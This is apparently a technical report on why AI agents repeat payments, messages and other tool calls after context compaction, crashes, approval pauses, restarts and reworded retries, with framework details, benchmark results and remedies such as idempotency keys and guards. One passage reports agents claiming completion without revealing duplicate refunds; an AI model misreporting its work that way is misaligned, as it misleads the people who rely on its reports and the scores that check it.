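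The most extreme case was GPT-5.5 on DataClaw, a benchmark of business questions. With compaction, 42% of its runs reached 100 or more calls to the model, while none did without it. Part of this increase comes from compaction itself, because each rewrite of the memory is also a call to the model. A run with 100 calls may contain only about 50 steps, but that is still very long for this model. GPT-5.5 normally took five to seven calls to answer a question about which of four exchanges had the highest average market value among mining companies. With compaction, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call, then took about 300 more actions to verify it.

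Different models repeat finished work for different reasons. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 together, 81% of repeated actions rechecked a value that was still in memory. For Gemini and GLM the figure was only 14%, and most of their repeated actions fetched data that a memory rewrite had dropped. A more complete summary could therefore help Gemini and GLM more than the GPT models.

GPT-5.5 reached 100 calls in 22% of runs on tasks with one to three steps and in 70% of runs on tasks with eleven or more. Compaction changed average accuracy by at most two points in any group, so a company that tested only for correct answers could miss the extra actions.

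An agent can also repeat itself when it still has its full history. Without compaction, Gemini and GLM repeated an identical action in 28% to 29% of their runs. A developer who finds a repeated payment after a compaction therefore can't assume that compaction caused it. The relevant baseline is how often the same agent repeats itself with its full history.

### Repeated reads and repeated payments

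In March 2026 the programmer 0xbyt4 (2026) submitted a fix to Hermes for agents that kept rereading the same files after compaction without making progress. The summary no longer showed which files the agent had read. Hermes also put finished items from the agent's to-do list back into the prompt after each compaction, which made the agent more likely to do them again.

With the fix, after each compaction Hermes lists the files the agent has already read and tells it not to read them again. It restores only the unfinished items on the to-do list. It also warns the agent about repeated reads and searches, and eventually blocks them. A maintainer accepted the change on March 10, then relaxed the blocking to cover only identical calls made one after another. The original version could have stopped an agent from rereading a file it had just edited.

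The same design would give payments little protection. If an agent paid an invoice, checked its email and paid the invoice again, the two identical payment calls would not be consecutive. Leaving finished items off the to-do list helps if the agent works only from that list. But if the user's original request names all 40 customers, the agent also needs a record of which ones it has already emailed.

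No published study seems to have counted repeated payments or messages after compaction, and the public bug reports from Hermes and Cursor are both about files. An engineer writing on tianpan.co warns that losing track of finished work can cause duplicate notifications and database records written twice, which is plausible but not a measurement. The closest real-world case is the café in Stockholm, where a staff member suspected that the agent had forgotten its earlier orders.

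Existing counts of repeated calls are weak evidence of how often agents repeat payments or messages. Sourati and colleagues' agents were answering questions, so most of their repeated actions looked up information or recalculated a result. Min and colleagues' agents could send money and messages, but the study counts all identical calls together, whether they list a customer's payments or make a new payment.

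Some of those repeated reads may prevent duplicates. An agent that has lost the names of the 25 customers should check the Sent folder again before it sends anything, and this check would count as a repeat if the agent had already made it before the compaction. But a second reminder with slightly different wording would not count, because the calls are not identical.

The missing figure would not be hard to obtain. Min and colleagues already restore the apps to the same state and run the agent with and without a new summary, so they could compare the payments and sent messages at the end of each run. Their five-action runs are probably too short, because an agent may need several steps to work out where it left off before it starts making payments again.

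## Why are calls issued again after a crash, a pause or a restart?

Unlike compaction, a crash can remove everything since the last save from an agent's record, at a moment nobody chose.

Agents stop for ordinary reasons, such as a server restarting for an update, a program running out of memory, or an overnight wait for a manager's approval. Most agent frameworks save the agent's state from time to time as a checkpoint, and after a stop they load the latest one so that the agent doesn't have to begin again. Loading a checkpoint restores only the agent's own records. If the agent paid a supplier after the checkpoint, the supplier keeps the money, but the resumed agent has no record of paying.

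### What the model reads when it resumes

In the earlier example of the $480 invoice, the harness can save the result only after the service has paid and returned a confirmation. If the process crashes between the payment and the save, the information the model has when it resumes depends on what the harness had already saved.

| Last thing saved | What the model reads on resuming | Likely next step |
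|---|---|---|
| The step before the call | An open invoice and no attempt to pay it | The model writes the payment call, apparently for the first time |
| The call without its result | A payment call with no answer | The harness resends the call, or the model writes it again |
| The confirmation | A paid invoice | The agent moves on |

When the payment call itself is missing from the agent's history, the model has no error to misread. The history ends just before the payment, so when the user or the harness tells the agent to continue, paying is the natural next step. The model could list recent payments first, but nothing in the history gives it a reason to.

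A call without a result is a better clue, if the model sees it. But the harness might resend the call without involving the model, or delete it, leaving the model no trace of the attempt. It might also replace the missing result with a message such as "tool call interrupted", which a model could easily take to mean that nothing happened.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, reduces the guesswork by saving the intention to act before sending anything. If no intention was saved, no outside action began. If one was saved and the software can certify that sending never started, it can safely drop the action. Otherwise, the software treats the outcome as unknown until a receipt from the service or a similar check settles it, because the fact that the process died is never counted as evidence that the action didn't happen.

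Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested what a live model does when the call is missing from its history. They connected Claude Code, running Qwen3-32B, to a simulated bank, with a checkpoint just before a transfer. When the agent was restored to that checkpoint after making the transfer, it sent the money again in all ten trials. It never did so in ten trials without a restore. The bank could recognize a repeated reference number, but the model made up a new one.

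Ten trials with one model is a small sample, and the checkpoint was right before the transfer, which is the worst place for it. The simulated bank also seems to have offered only transfers, so the model may have had no way to check for an earlier transfer. Still, it is unsurprising that the restored model repeated the transfer, since it had the same information as before the first one.

Trofimov and Novikov summarize another crash study with live agents, *When to Cross the Rubicon*. In its 30 runs, agents reported completion without revealing duplicate effects, and a customer service benchmark's scoring program accepted a refund that the agent had made twice.

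Zheng and colleagues also collected at least 45 reports of problems with tool calls from the users and developers of 12 agent frameworks. The number shows that such problems are widespread, but it is a poor measure of duplicates after restarts. One of the cited reports is about an undo function that reverted other agents' work, and another is about payment notifications that arrived twice. Popular frameworks also get more reports because more people use them.

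### A crash between the effect and the record

How much an agent repeats after a crash depends on how its framework divides the work. LangGraph, made by LangChain, arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps called nodes. LangChain's *Durable execution* explains that a resumed run starts again from the beginning of the node where it stopped, not from the same line of code.

If one LangGraph node pays ten invoices and the process dies just after the tenth payment, the resumed run pays all ten again. If each payment has its own node, LangGraph can skip the nodes it has recorded as finished. A setting with three values determines how many it has recorded.

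| Setting | When LangGraph saves | Payments at risk if the process dies just after the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| "exit" | When the run ends or pauses | All ten |
| "async" | While the next node runs | The tenth and possibly the ninth |
| "sync" | Before the next node starts | The tenth |

Even with the safest setting, the tenth payment can still be repeated, because LangGraph can't save a result before the node has produced it. LangChain therefore advises developers to use idempotency keys or check for existing results.

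Other frameworks have the same gap. LlamaIndex's *Durable workflows* says that a resumed run skips finished steps but restarts an interrupted step from the top, so that step's side effects must be safe to repeat. The workflow tool n8n repeats more. According to a reply in the forum thread *Worker Crash Mid Execution in queue*, it marks a job as successful only after the whole workflow completes. If the worker process dies earlier, the queue hands out the job again, even though some of the job's effects may already have happened.

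Temporal's durable workflow engine is designed to keep long-running programs going through crashes. Developers put each action outside the program, such as a payment, in a function called an activity. Temporal's *Idempotent distributed transactions* explains that after a crash, the engine replays the workflow from its saved history. It reuses the results of finished activities but retries any that were still in progress.

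This protects every payment whose success is recorded in Temporal's history. But Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker that finishes an activity and crashes just before reporting it. The history then contains no record of success, so Temporal runs the activity again. A user quotes the full passage, including its example of duplicate charges, in *Committing to DB at the end of an activity and Activity Idempotency*. The passage is about software in general and involves no language model.

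When Temporal runs an agent built with OpenAI's agent kit, it saves the model's replies as well as the results of activities, according to Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*. If the model has already written "pay invoice 1182, $480", the restarted workflow uses the same text instead of asking the model for a new decision.

Tools get this protection only if a developer turns them into activities. An ordinary function tool runs inside the workflow, which Temporal replays after a restart, so a payment sent from the tool could go out again. Temporal tells developers not to make network requests inside a workflow.

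Anthropic's kit for building agents, the Agent SDK, saves the conversation instead of a sequence of steps. It writes each prompt, tool call, result and response to disk. When a session resumes, the model receives the saved conversation and decides what to do next. Anthropic's guide to sessions doesn't cover cases where a tool call took effect but its result wasn't saved.

The session file also stays on the machine that created it unless the developer copies it or connects shared storage, so an agent that restarts on a different server may begin with no history. Anthropic suggests that developers save important results separately and pass them to a new session, which it says is often more robust than moving transcripts. For a billing agent, the saved results could be a list of the invoices it has paid.

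### A pause for approval

Approval pauses are meant to make agents safer, but they also stop and resume the run. The sample program in OpenAI's *Human in the loop* saves the run's state when a tool needs approval, then loads it later and resumes with the person's decision. The tool doesn't run before that decision, so the pause alone doesn't repeat the call. OpenAI's *Running agents* tells developers to treat an approval as a paused run, not a new turn in the conversation, to keep the history consistent.

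LangGraph's pause function stops a node partway through, but when a person responds, the node starts again from the beginning. LangChain warns that anything before the pause will run again, which can create duplicate records. For example, a node that creates a purchase order, asks a manager to approve it and then pays will create one order before the pause and a second after the manager approves.

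Repeated questions make this worse. Suppose a node emails a manager to ask for a budget code, pauses, checks the answer and asks again if the code is invalid. LangChain warns against writing this as a loop inside one node, because the first resume replays one round, the second replays two, and so on. If the manager's third answer is valid, three emails would have been enough, but the node also sends

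1 + 2 + 3 = 6 repeats,

for a total of nine emails. No crash or network fault is necessary, and the language model may play no part.

In the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a user named Anthony asked whether a node's code can detect that the node is resuming. His team was getting duplicate log entries, and some of its code was supposed to run only once before each approval. Another member replied that the node restarts by design and that there is no supported way to detect a resume. An internal flag exists, but it also switches on during ordinary retries.

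The reply suggested moving the one-time work to an earlier node or storing a marker showing that the work is done. If the paused node sets the marker, it may be missing when the node restarts, because LangGraph normally saves a node's changes only after the node finishes. Anthony chose separate nodes.

LangGraph can also save the result of a task, a smaller unit inside a node, and reuse it after a pause. In *LangGraph HITL*, the developer anton reports that this worked on his own computer, but when he deployed the program on LangGraph's server, the tasks ran again on every resume and no error appeared. He traced the problem to the server supplying its storage too late for the tasks to use it. This is one developer's account, but it is a good reason to test approvals in the deployed system.

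Developers can avoid putting effects before the pause by using LangChain's ready-made approval layer, which holds a tool call until somebody has reviewed it. Duplicates can still happen when a reviewer answers several requests together. LangChain's *Human in the loop* warns that if one answer is invalid, the tools for the other requests can run while those requests still appear pending. A reviewer who answers them again runs the tools a second time.

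### When a reviewer edits the action

A model may also issue a call again because a reviewer changed it before approving it. Suppose the model proposes to pay a $480 invoice, but the reviewer knows about an $80 credit and changes the amount to $400. After the service pays $400, the payment doesn't match the model's instructions, so the model treats the full $480 as still due and issues the original call again. If somebody approves it, the supplier receives $880.

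LangChain issue 33787, filed in November 2025, apparently describes this pattern. According to the Agent Ledger project, which makes an open-source tool that blocks repeated calls, the agent attempted its original action again after a person had edited it. This account is second-hand, and the project has a product to promote. It describes duplicate execution as a risk and doesn't identify any action that went through twice.

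LangChain's own documentation makes the report more believable. The company advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because large changes may lead the model to run the tool several times. By default, the approval layer now also adds a note to the result of an edited call, telling the model that a reviewer replaced the original. The note should help if the model repeats the call only because it lacks that information, but the model might still try again if the user's request appears unfinished.

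Agent Ledger lists two similar reports. In a LangGraph approval flow from June 2025, one sensitive call produced three results. The action may have run three times, or the framework may have recorded the result more than once. In a clearer case of duplication, reported in October 2025, an agent built with the LiveKit framework lost the result of an interrupted tool call, ran the call again and created two identical reservations.

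### Restarting a task that looks stuck

Someone watching an agent that has shown no progress for ten minutes can't easily tell whether it has crashed or is waiting for a slow service. If they restart the agent, it may repeat the action whose result it was waiting for.

LangGraph can issue a call again even if the user resumes the old run. A reply to CxyZyr in *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution* warns against cancelling a run while a node is working, because the framework will run that node again on resuming. If the user opens a new session and pastes in the original request, the agent may have no record of the earlier work.

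Automatic restarts involve the same guess. According to Temporal's *Activity Execution*, the engine infers that an activity is lost when a time limit passes. Temporal's example agent allows ten seconds for a weather lookup. If a developer copied that limit for a payment that takes twelve seconds, Temporal could start a second attempt before the first succeeded. A longer limit would make such overlaps rarer but delay recovery after a real crash.

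Planned restarts are easier to handle. Since version 1.2, LangGraph has had a graceful shutdown that lets the current step finish and saves a checkpoint before the run stops. An operator can use it before a software update, but it can't help if the machine loses power.

### Two copies of one session

A restart can also leave two copies of an agent working at once if the old copy never stopped. According to a reply in the Temporal forum thread *Is it sufficient for the safety of an activity*, Temporal starts another attempt when an activity can no longer send its regular heartbeat signal, even though the first attempt may still be running and the engine can't confirm that it has stopped.

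Checking for an existing payment first offers little protection here. If both copies list the payments at 10:00:00, both find none, and both pay a second later. Each copy decides sensibly from an up-to-date list, unlike an agent misled by a late commit or a lagging read-back.

Users can copy a session on purpose. Anthropic's SDK can fork a session, which copies its history into a new session and leaves the original intact. Forking is meant for trying a different approach, but both sessions can act on the real world. If somebody forks a billing session just before it pays an invoice and then tells both sessions to continue, each history shows the invoice as unpaid, so both sessions may pay it.

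If the program that starts a workflow gives it a fixed ID, such as the invoice number, Temporal rejects a second workflow with that ID while the first is running or after it has completed. This would stop a user from starting the same billing job twice, but it would not stop an activity from overlapping with its own retry.

There is less public evidence for duplicates from parallel copies than for those from approval pauses. Zheng and colleagues list a report of parallel agents making repeated commits in OpenHands, a coding agent, but give no details of how it happened. These duplicates may be hard to recognize because each copy's history looks normal and contains only one payment.

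### Preventing the repeat without learning the outcome

A system can prevent a second payment without knowing whether the first one worked. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) separates these two problems in a test of software that carries out agents' tool calls. The calls add an alert to a list, create or update a ticket, or move a case to its next stage. Xu injected ten classes of fault, including crashes at different points, lost replies, repeated requests and failed writes to disk. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and the simulated target kept its own record of every effect.

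The full system saves each action before sending it, gives it a key that the target recognizes, and checks the target after a crash. Xu compared it with three simpler systems and with versions that lacked particular safeguards. The table gives the counts for one platform, which were the same on the other.

| System | Repeated effects in 200 crash and replay trials | Unresolved outcomes in 100 crashes after an effect |
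|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler systems | 117 | 34 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |
| Full system without the check afterward | 0 | 100 |

Without the check, the key prevented every duplicate, but the system never determined the outcome of the action. In the invoice example, the supplier would have exactly one payment, but the agent couldn't mark the invoice as paid. A person would have to look up the payment, and might pay again if they guessed wrong. The simpler systems had fewer unresolved outcomes, probably because repeating an action usually returned a confirmation.

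The record saved in advance also helps recovery. When Xu removed it and the functions that depend on it, the target's key still prevented duplicates, but recovery succeeded in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full system.

The figure of 117 depends on the mix of actions, so it isn't a general rate. In a follow-up test with lost or delayed replies, each simpler system repeated every alert and ticket update but never moved a case twice. The target accepts a move only if the case is at the expected stage, so it rejected the second request. Some of the repeated ticket updates may also have been harmless.

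The protection cut throughput to about one-seventh of the simplest system's, from 319 to 42 operations per second on Linux and from 21 to 3 on Windows. The typical extra delay on Windows was about 91 milliseconds, which hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for each model reply but could matter to a company that runs thousands of agents on shared storage. The full system also does not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so 75 of 100 trials with faults in saving that evidence ended unresolved.

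Xu's trials replayed 96 recorded model responses, so no model had to decide what to do next from an incomplete history. After each crash, the system still had the original call and could resend it with the same key. This is more like a restart in Temporal, which keeps the model's replies, than a resumed conversation in which the model writes the payment call again. In Zheng and colleagues' ten trials, the bank could also recognize repeated requests, but the live model wrote each transfer with a new reference number, and the bank accepted all ten.

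## Why does a second attempt often differ from the first?

When an ordinary program retries a payment, it usually still has the request in memory and sends the same bytes again. A model instead reads a prompt that now ends with an error and writes a new tool call. The new call may be identical to the first, but the model may also reword a description, reorder the fields, choose another tool for the same purpose or make up a new idempotency key.

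tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) argues that the usual protection against duplicates assumes a caller that repeats its request byte for byte, and that agents break this assumption. That is true of retries the model writes. When an HTTP client or an agent framework resends a call on its own, the bytes normally stay the same.

In one of Li's traces from the LIMBO sandbox, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a software release on Mastodon, and the request timed out although the post had gone up. The agent sent the announcement again without checking. Its first call began with the platform name, but its second began with the idempotency key. Only one post appeared, because both calls included the same key and the service recognized it. A service that compared the raw text of requests to detect duplicates would have published the announcement twice.

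Models often write a second call when the outcome of the first is unclear. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages, with four kinds of uncertain outcome. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an action equivalent to the one it had already sent. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. These figures count both exact and reworded repeats, so they don't measure how often the wording changed.

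### Comparing fingerprints

A service can look for repeats by computing a hash, a short code calculated from the text of each request. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single character gives a different one.

Suppose a payment service rejects any request whose fingerprint matches that of an earlier request from the same day. An agent pays a consultant $650 with the note "Invoice 1042, July consulting". The payment goes through, but the reply gets lost, so the agent tries again with the note "July consulting (invoice 1042)". The amount and recipient are the same, but the new wording changes the fingerprint, so the service accepts the second payment and the consultant receives $1,300.

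Suppose a shop identifies repeat orders by comparing the item, quantity and address. An agent orders a keyboard for a new employee in the morning and an identical one for another new employee in the afternoon. Because all three details match, the shop treats the afternoon order as a repeat and returns the morning's confirmation. The agent treats the second order as successful, but the shop sends only one keyboard.

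| What the agent sends | Intended effects | Fingerprints | Actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment, retried with the same note | 1 | Same | 1 |
| One payment, retried with a reworded note | 1 | Different | 2 |
| Two keyboard orders with different delivery notes | 2 | Different | 2 |
| Two keyboard orders with identical details | 2 | Same | 1 |

AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS* describes a message queue that can compute a SHA-256 hash of each message's body and drop repeats that arrive within five minutes. Another page of the AWS documentation covers cases where the hash isn't enough. A program might put a retry counter in the message, so that two copies of it look different, or send two messages with the same body that the queue should process separately.

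AWS's guidance for people building agents, *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, recommends making an idempotency key from a hash of the workflow's ID, the task type and the request body. It warns against including the time of the retry, because the key would then change with every attempt. But the key also changes if the model rewords the request body. Including the workflow's ID distinguishes identical orders from separate jobs, though two identical keyboard orders within one job would still count as one.

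The wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues tested creates a key by hashing the agent's ID, the type of action, its contents and a time bucket, the block of time in which the request falls. The bucket allows an identical order to go through later, but it can also make the wrapper miss a repeat. With five-minute buckets, a retry sent 30 seconds after the original falls into a new bucket 10% of the time (30/300). This matters only when the model writes the call again and the wrapper computes a new key, because the wrapper reuses one key for its own retries.

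### Missed duplicates and blocked orders

A developer can make the fingerprint less sensitive to wording, but this makes it more likely to block a legitimate request. Sorting the fields before computing the hash is safe, because the order of named fields normally has no meaning. Ignoring the note would catch the reworded payment to the consultant, but it would also block a $650 payment for invoice 1043 if the August bill was the same amount as July's.

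How strict the check should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the share of look-alike requests that are accidental repeats, D the cost of letting a duplicate through and B the cost of blocking a request that somebody wanted. Blocking every look-alike is worthwhile if

q × D > (1 − q) × B.

If a duplicate payment takes $20 of staff time to refund and a missed order costs $60, blocking a second request is worthwhile only if q, the probability that it is a duplicate, exceeds 60/80, or 75%. The threshold is lower for emails to customers, which nobody can take back. Developers rarely know q, but it is probably much higher in the minute after a timeout than at other times.

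Rules written for each tool can reduce missed duplicates with few wrong matches. Xu and colleagues tested such rules on 27 high-risk tools, using 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. The rules reduced missed duplicates from 45 pairs (13.9%) to 3 (0.9%) and never matched two calls with different effects. With 324 pairs, the true rate of wrong matches could still be almost 1%. The result also depends on whether agents in real use reword their calls in the ways the test covered.

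The two keyboard orders have identical text, so no rule about wording can separate them; they differ in what the user wanted. In AWS's *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (2021), Malcolm Featonby notes that a customer who sends two identical requests for a cloud server may want two servers. Amazon therefore prefers that the caller attach its own identifier to each request. An ordinary program can store that identifier in a variable and send it again when it retries, but an agent may have to copy it from its prompt, which may no longer contain it.

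Xu and colleagues instead tie each action to the moment the user confirmed it. The agent may order two keyboards if the user confirms each one separately, but only one if the user confirms once, however many times the agent proposes the order. Their system, CapLease, also lets a single confirmation cover a fixed number of actions. The method works only if the confirmation keeps the same ID when the software asks again. Otherwise, a user who clicks "yes" again after a timeout, thinking it is the same request, authorizes another payment.

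tianpan.co recommends building the key from the action's place in the agent's plan: the run's ID, the step number and the tool's name. Rewording the note then makes no difference, and two keyboards ordered at different steps both go through. But the method misses a repeat if the model decides at two points in its plan to pay the same bill. A summary that drops the first payment could easily lead to this. For these cases, tianpan.co suggests measuring how similar in meaning a new call is to recent ones, and asking for confirmation above a chosen threshold. That seems reasonable as a last check, though "Invoice 1042" and "Invoice 1043" would probably look nearly identical to such a measure.

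Duplicates are harder to catch when the agent switches tools. If a batch request to add ten database rows times out, the agent may add the rows one at a time with another tool. If a bank transfer appears to fail, the agent may pay by card instead. The card company has no record of the transfer, so even a correctly reused key would not prevent a second payment. Within a single system, the keys recommended by AWS and tianpan.co both include the kind of task or tool, so they change when the agent switches. None of these sources reports how often agents do this.

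### Changed and missing keys

An idempotency key makes wording less important, but the agent has to send it with the first request and reuse it when retrying. In one set of LIMBO experiments, Li changed the services so that every action that isn't safe to repeat accepted a key, which greatly reduced duplicates overall. The table covers requests that agents resent during late commits.

| Key on the two attempts | Repeated requests | Share that produced a duplicate |
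|---|---|---|
| Same key on both | 432 | 0% |
| No key on the original | 56 | 68% |
| New key on the retry | 2 | 100% |

Of the 490 repeated requests, 58 (12%) were not protected by an idempotency key, even though every service offered this protection. All of the duplicates came from those 58. The other 432 requests produced none, which is the result idempotency keys are designed to achieve.

In most of these cases, the mistake was sending the first request without a key, since a key added only to the retry offers no protection. Li doesn't explain why 32% of these cases avoided a duplicate. Some runs included software that attaches keys automatically, which may have protected a few of them.

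In the two cases with a new key, the model had generated the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the original. An idempotency key has to identify the payment, so a service that receives "invoice-1042-retry1" makes another payment. Naming each attempt separately would be sensible in a log. Two cases are too few to estimate how often models generate new keys for retries.

A model can also keep the right key but change the rest of the request. LIMBO's billing service, which follows Stripe's rules, rejects a request that reuses a key with different details. This prevents a second charge, but the agent receives an error and may then make up a new key.

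Copying a key correctly doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can pass on codes and links without altering them. One of its 33 tasks involves retrying with an idempotency key. All seven commercial models with published per-task scores passed it in all three runs, including GPT-4o, which passed only 23% of the full set. No model could reproduce an 8,192-byte web address from earlier in a conversation, but idempotency keys are usually far shorter. These were older models, and success on one task doesn't show that a model will reuse a key when nothing in the task draws attention to it.

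Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a retry. This would prevent the "-retry1" mistake, but the harness would still have to recognize that a reworded call has the same purpose as an earlier one, which fingerprints handle badly.

### RetryBench: choosing between two keys

Liu and colleagues tested whether models pick the right key when the prompt contains two. Their benchmark, RetryBench (October 2026), uses four software tasks: starting an automated build, opening an issue, publishing a release and posting a review comment. In each task, the original request has timed out and a lookup has found no sign of it. The model makes a single decision, and a program then works out the result in each of three cases: the original request never ran, it is still running, or it finished but the lookup was out of date.

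Their rule allows a retry only if the original attempt is proven to have ended without an effect or a key protects the retry. The key protects the retry only if it is the original request's key, the retry asks for the same operation with the same contents, and the service still holds the key when the retry arrives. A reworded request therefore isn't protected, even with the correct key.

In the main experiment, the prompt includes everything the model needs to apply the rule. It states that the lookup may be out of date, that the service keeps keys for 24 hours and that all calls happen within 30 seconds. It also includes the original request's key, such as "key-A". The right choice is to retry with that key, which gives exactly one effect in all three histories.

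Liu and colleagues then added one line about a useless second key, "key-B", and varied only the key's description. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the valid key in all 40 decisions under every description, but GPT-5.6 Luna did not.

| Description of the useless key | Luna used the valid key | Luna used the useless key | Luna left the task unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key in the prompt | 40 | 0 | 0 |
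| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The name "recovery key" probably misled Luna because it sounds like a key for recovering from the timeout. It often led Luna to disregard the correct rule, which was in the same prompt. Even so, this wording caused Luna to leave the task unresolved more often than to retry unsafely with the wrong key.

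A developer who counted only duplicates would find the last two rows equally good, because neither description led to any. Counting only successful outcomes would also mislead, because a retry with the useless key still produces exactly one effect if the original request never ran. All 11 of Luna's unsafe retries therefore succeed in that history, but each produces a duplicate in the other two.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with three new phrasings of each kind. Luna used the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the useless key was described as some sort of "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when it had a neutral description. Small changes in wording still mattered. Luna used the valid key 39 times out of 40 when the useless one was "not suggested for use", but only 25 times when the note read "not an endorsement". A real prompt could contain a second key if, for example, a tool's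 log showed one from another request. Liu and colleagues don't estimate how often that happens.

The order of the options can affect whether a model retries, as can the wording of a key. In the researchers' option-order experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried less often when "retry" came first, even though the facts about the timeout were always the same. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders, so a few unusual arrangements can't explain the difference. The effect was largest when GPT-5.4 had to decide about a review comment and the prompt didn't mention how strong the evidence was. In that case, it retried in 1 of 12 decisions with "retry" listed first, compared with 24 of 36 otherwise.

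RetryBench has only four tasks, which the researchers chose themselves, and allows one decision in each. The models ran without reasoning and could write at most 256 tokens. A model that reasons first might notice that "key-B" is useless. An agent with more steps could return to a task it had left unresolved, or send another request and create a duplicate.

Sol's perfect score also doesn't show that it is careful in general. In Lia and Dipta's BACKDROP benchmark, where agents worked through whole tasks without these explicit rules, Sol mishandled server errors more often than Luna.

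## Do the usual remedies against duplicate requests work on agents?

Engineers usually prevent duplicate requests in four ways: giving careful instructions, checking before each retry, waiting for slow requests to finish, and using an idempotency key. Li tested all four in the LIMBO sandbox on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Idempotency keys worked best overall, but they are the only remedy that the service has to support.

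### Written advice

Advice is the easiest remedy to add, and it targets misread errors. Li added a short list of rules to the agent's standing instructions, including that a timeout or server error doesn't mean the action failed. The agent was to check before repeating an action, allow for out-of-date lists and reuse the same key on a retry. If it couldn't confirm the outcome, it was to ask a person or report the action as uncertain.

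The table shows the share of episodes with a fault in which the agent produced a duplicate. "Reflection" is a generic prompt, given to the model after each error, to think about why the call failed. The last two columns are software remedies.

| Model | No remedy (%) | Advice (%) | Reflection (%) | Check before retry (%) | Guard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 20 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 24 |
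| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 23 | 29 | 27 | 24 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 40 | 32 | 42 | 35 | 23 |

The advice helped the weakest model and changed little for the strongest two, which usually checked after a timeout anyway. It also lengthened the average episode from 15,500 to 18,700 tokens. Although the advice mentioned asking a person, agents spent less time waiting for the operator, with the average falling from 0.6 to 0.3 simulated minutes. Perhaps the emphasis on checking made agents more willing to trust what they found.

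Advice might help more in ordinary use, because LIMBO's tasks already ask for each action to happen exactly once.

Instructions can also correct the opposite mistake, leaving work undone. Retinraj gave GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna tasks in which the first request had never run, so the agent needed to send it again. With the original wording, Sol did so correctly in 0 of 144 episodes and Luna in 10. When Retinraj added one sentence explaining that "exactly one" referred to the final effect, not the number of attempts, the counts rose to 144 and 132. A step-by-step recovery procedure brought both models to 144.

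The models apparently read "exactly one" as a limit on attempts. LIMBO's "exactly once" sentence did not have this effect, so the problem depends on the wording and the task. A developer who adds such a sentence to prevent duplicates should test whether the agent still retries when it needs to.

### Checking before each retry

Software around the model can enforce the check instead of relying on the model to run it. This addresses duplicates caused by lost acknowledgements and misleading server errors.

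In August 2026, Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The wrapper attaches a key to each request. After an ambiguous response, it pauses and runs a check written for that action before it allows a retry.

The 300 runs covered two tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row and create a matching record. The chance of a timeout was 5%, 20% or 35%, depending on the fault level. The simulator also introduced delays before changes became visible, half-finished changes and conflicts.

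| Task | Fault level | Duplicates, baseline (%) | Duplicates, wrapper (%) | Success, baseline (%) | Success, wrapper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20 | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44 | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Activate customer | High | 72 | 20 | 64 | 100 |
| Record invoice | Low | 32 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52 | 16 | 96 | 96 |
| Record invoice | High | 76 | 20 | 96 | 100 |

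The wrapper's reductions are large, but they are relative to a baseline agent that the researchers had instructed to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Li's "check before retry" condition imitates the wrapper on agents without such instructions. It lowered the duplicate rate only for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, from 40% to 35%.

The sample is also small, and for the customer task the differences in duplicates at the low and medium fault levels narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Some runs with duplicates must have been counted as successes, since the wrapped agent scored 100% on that task even when 20% of its runs contained a duplicate.

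Mansoor and colleagues separately tested which part of the wrapper helped. An agent that retried without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. With the full wrapper, the figures were 72% and 28%. A version that checked but never retried did about as well or slightly better, with 80% success and 20% duplicates. Retrying can fix a real failure, but it can also create another duplicate.

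The main drawback is that a developer must write a check for each kind of action. Each check must also cover the whole result. A check that only confirms that an invoice record exists will pass an invoice that the service created without filling in the amount.

### A guard that does more than check

Besides running the check, Li's guard attaches keys where a service accepts them. If a service's list may be out of date, the guard waits for the documented lag to pass and checks again. If a service offers no way to check, the guard blocks an unsafe repeat and asks the agent to consult a person. It also adds a note to the prompt when an outcome is unknown. The program is under 200 lines long and barely changed the number of tool calls.

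Li measures exactly-once success, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task without a duplicate. The guard raised this share from 59% to 76% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, bringing it level with the other models. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 74% to 76%.

GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse with the guard, falling from 79% to 76%, because of how it responded to late commits. According to its note, the guard would check before any identical retry. With this note, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-commit episodes instead of 12%, and checked and retried in 88% instead of 59%. Neither the model's check nor the guard's can find a payment that hasn't happened yet, so the duplicate rate after late commits rose from 50% to 71%.

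Li therefore recommends that a guard attach keys silently, or report that the outcome is uncertain without stating that it will be resolved. This seems sensible, although the tests don't include a guard that reports uncertainty this way.

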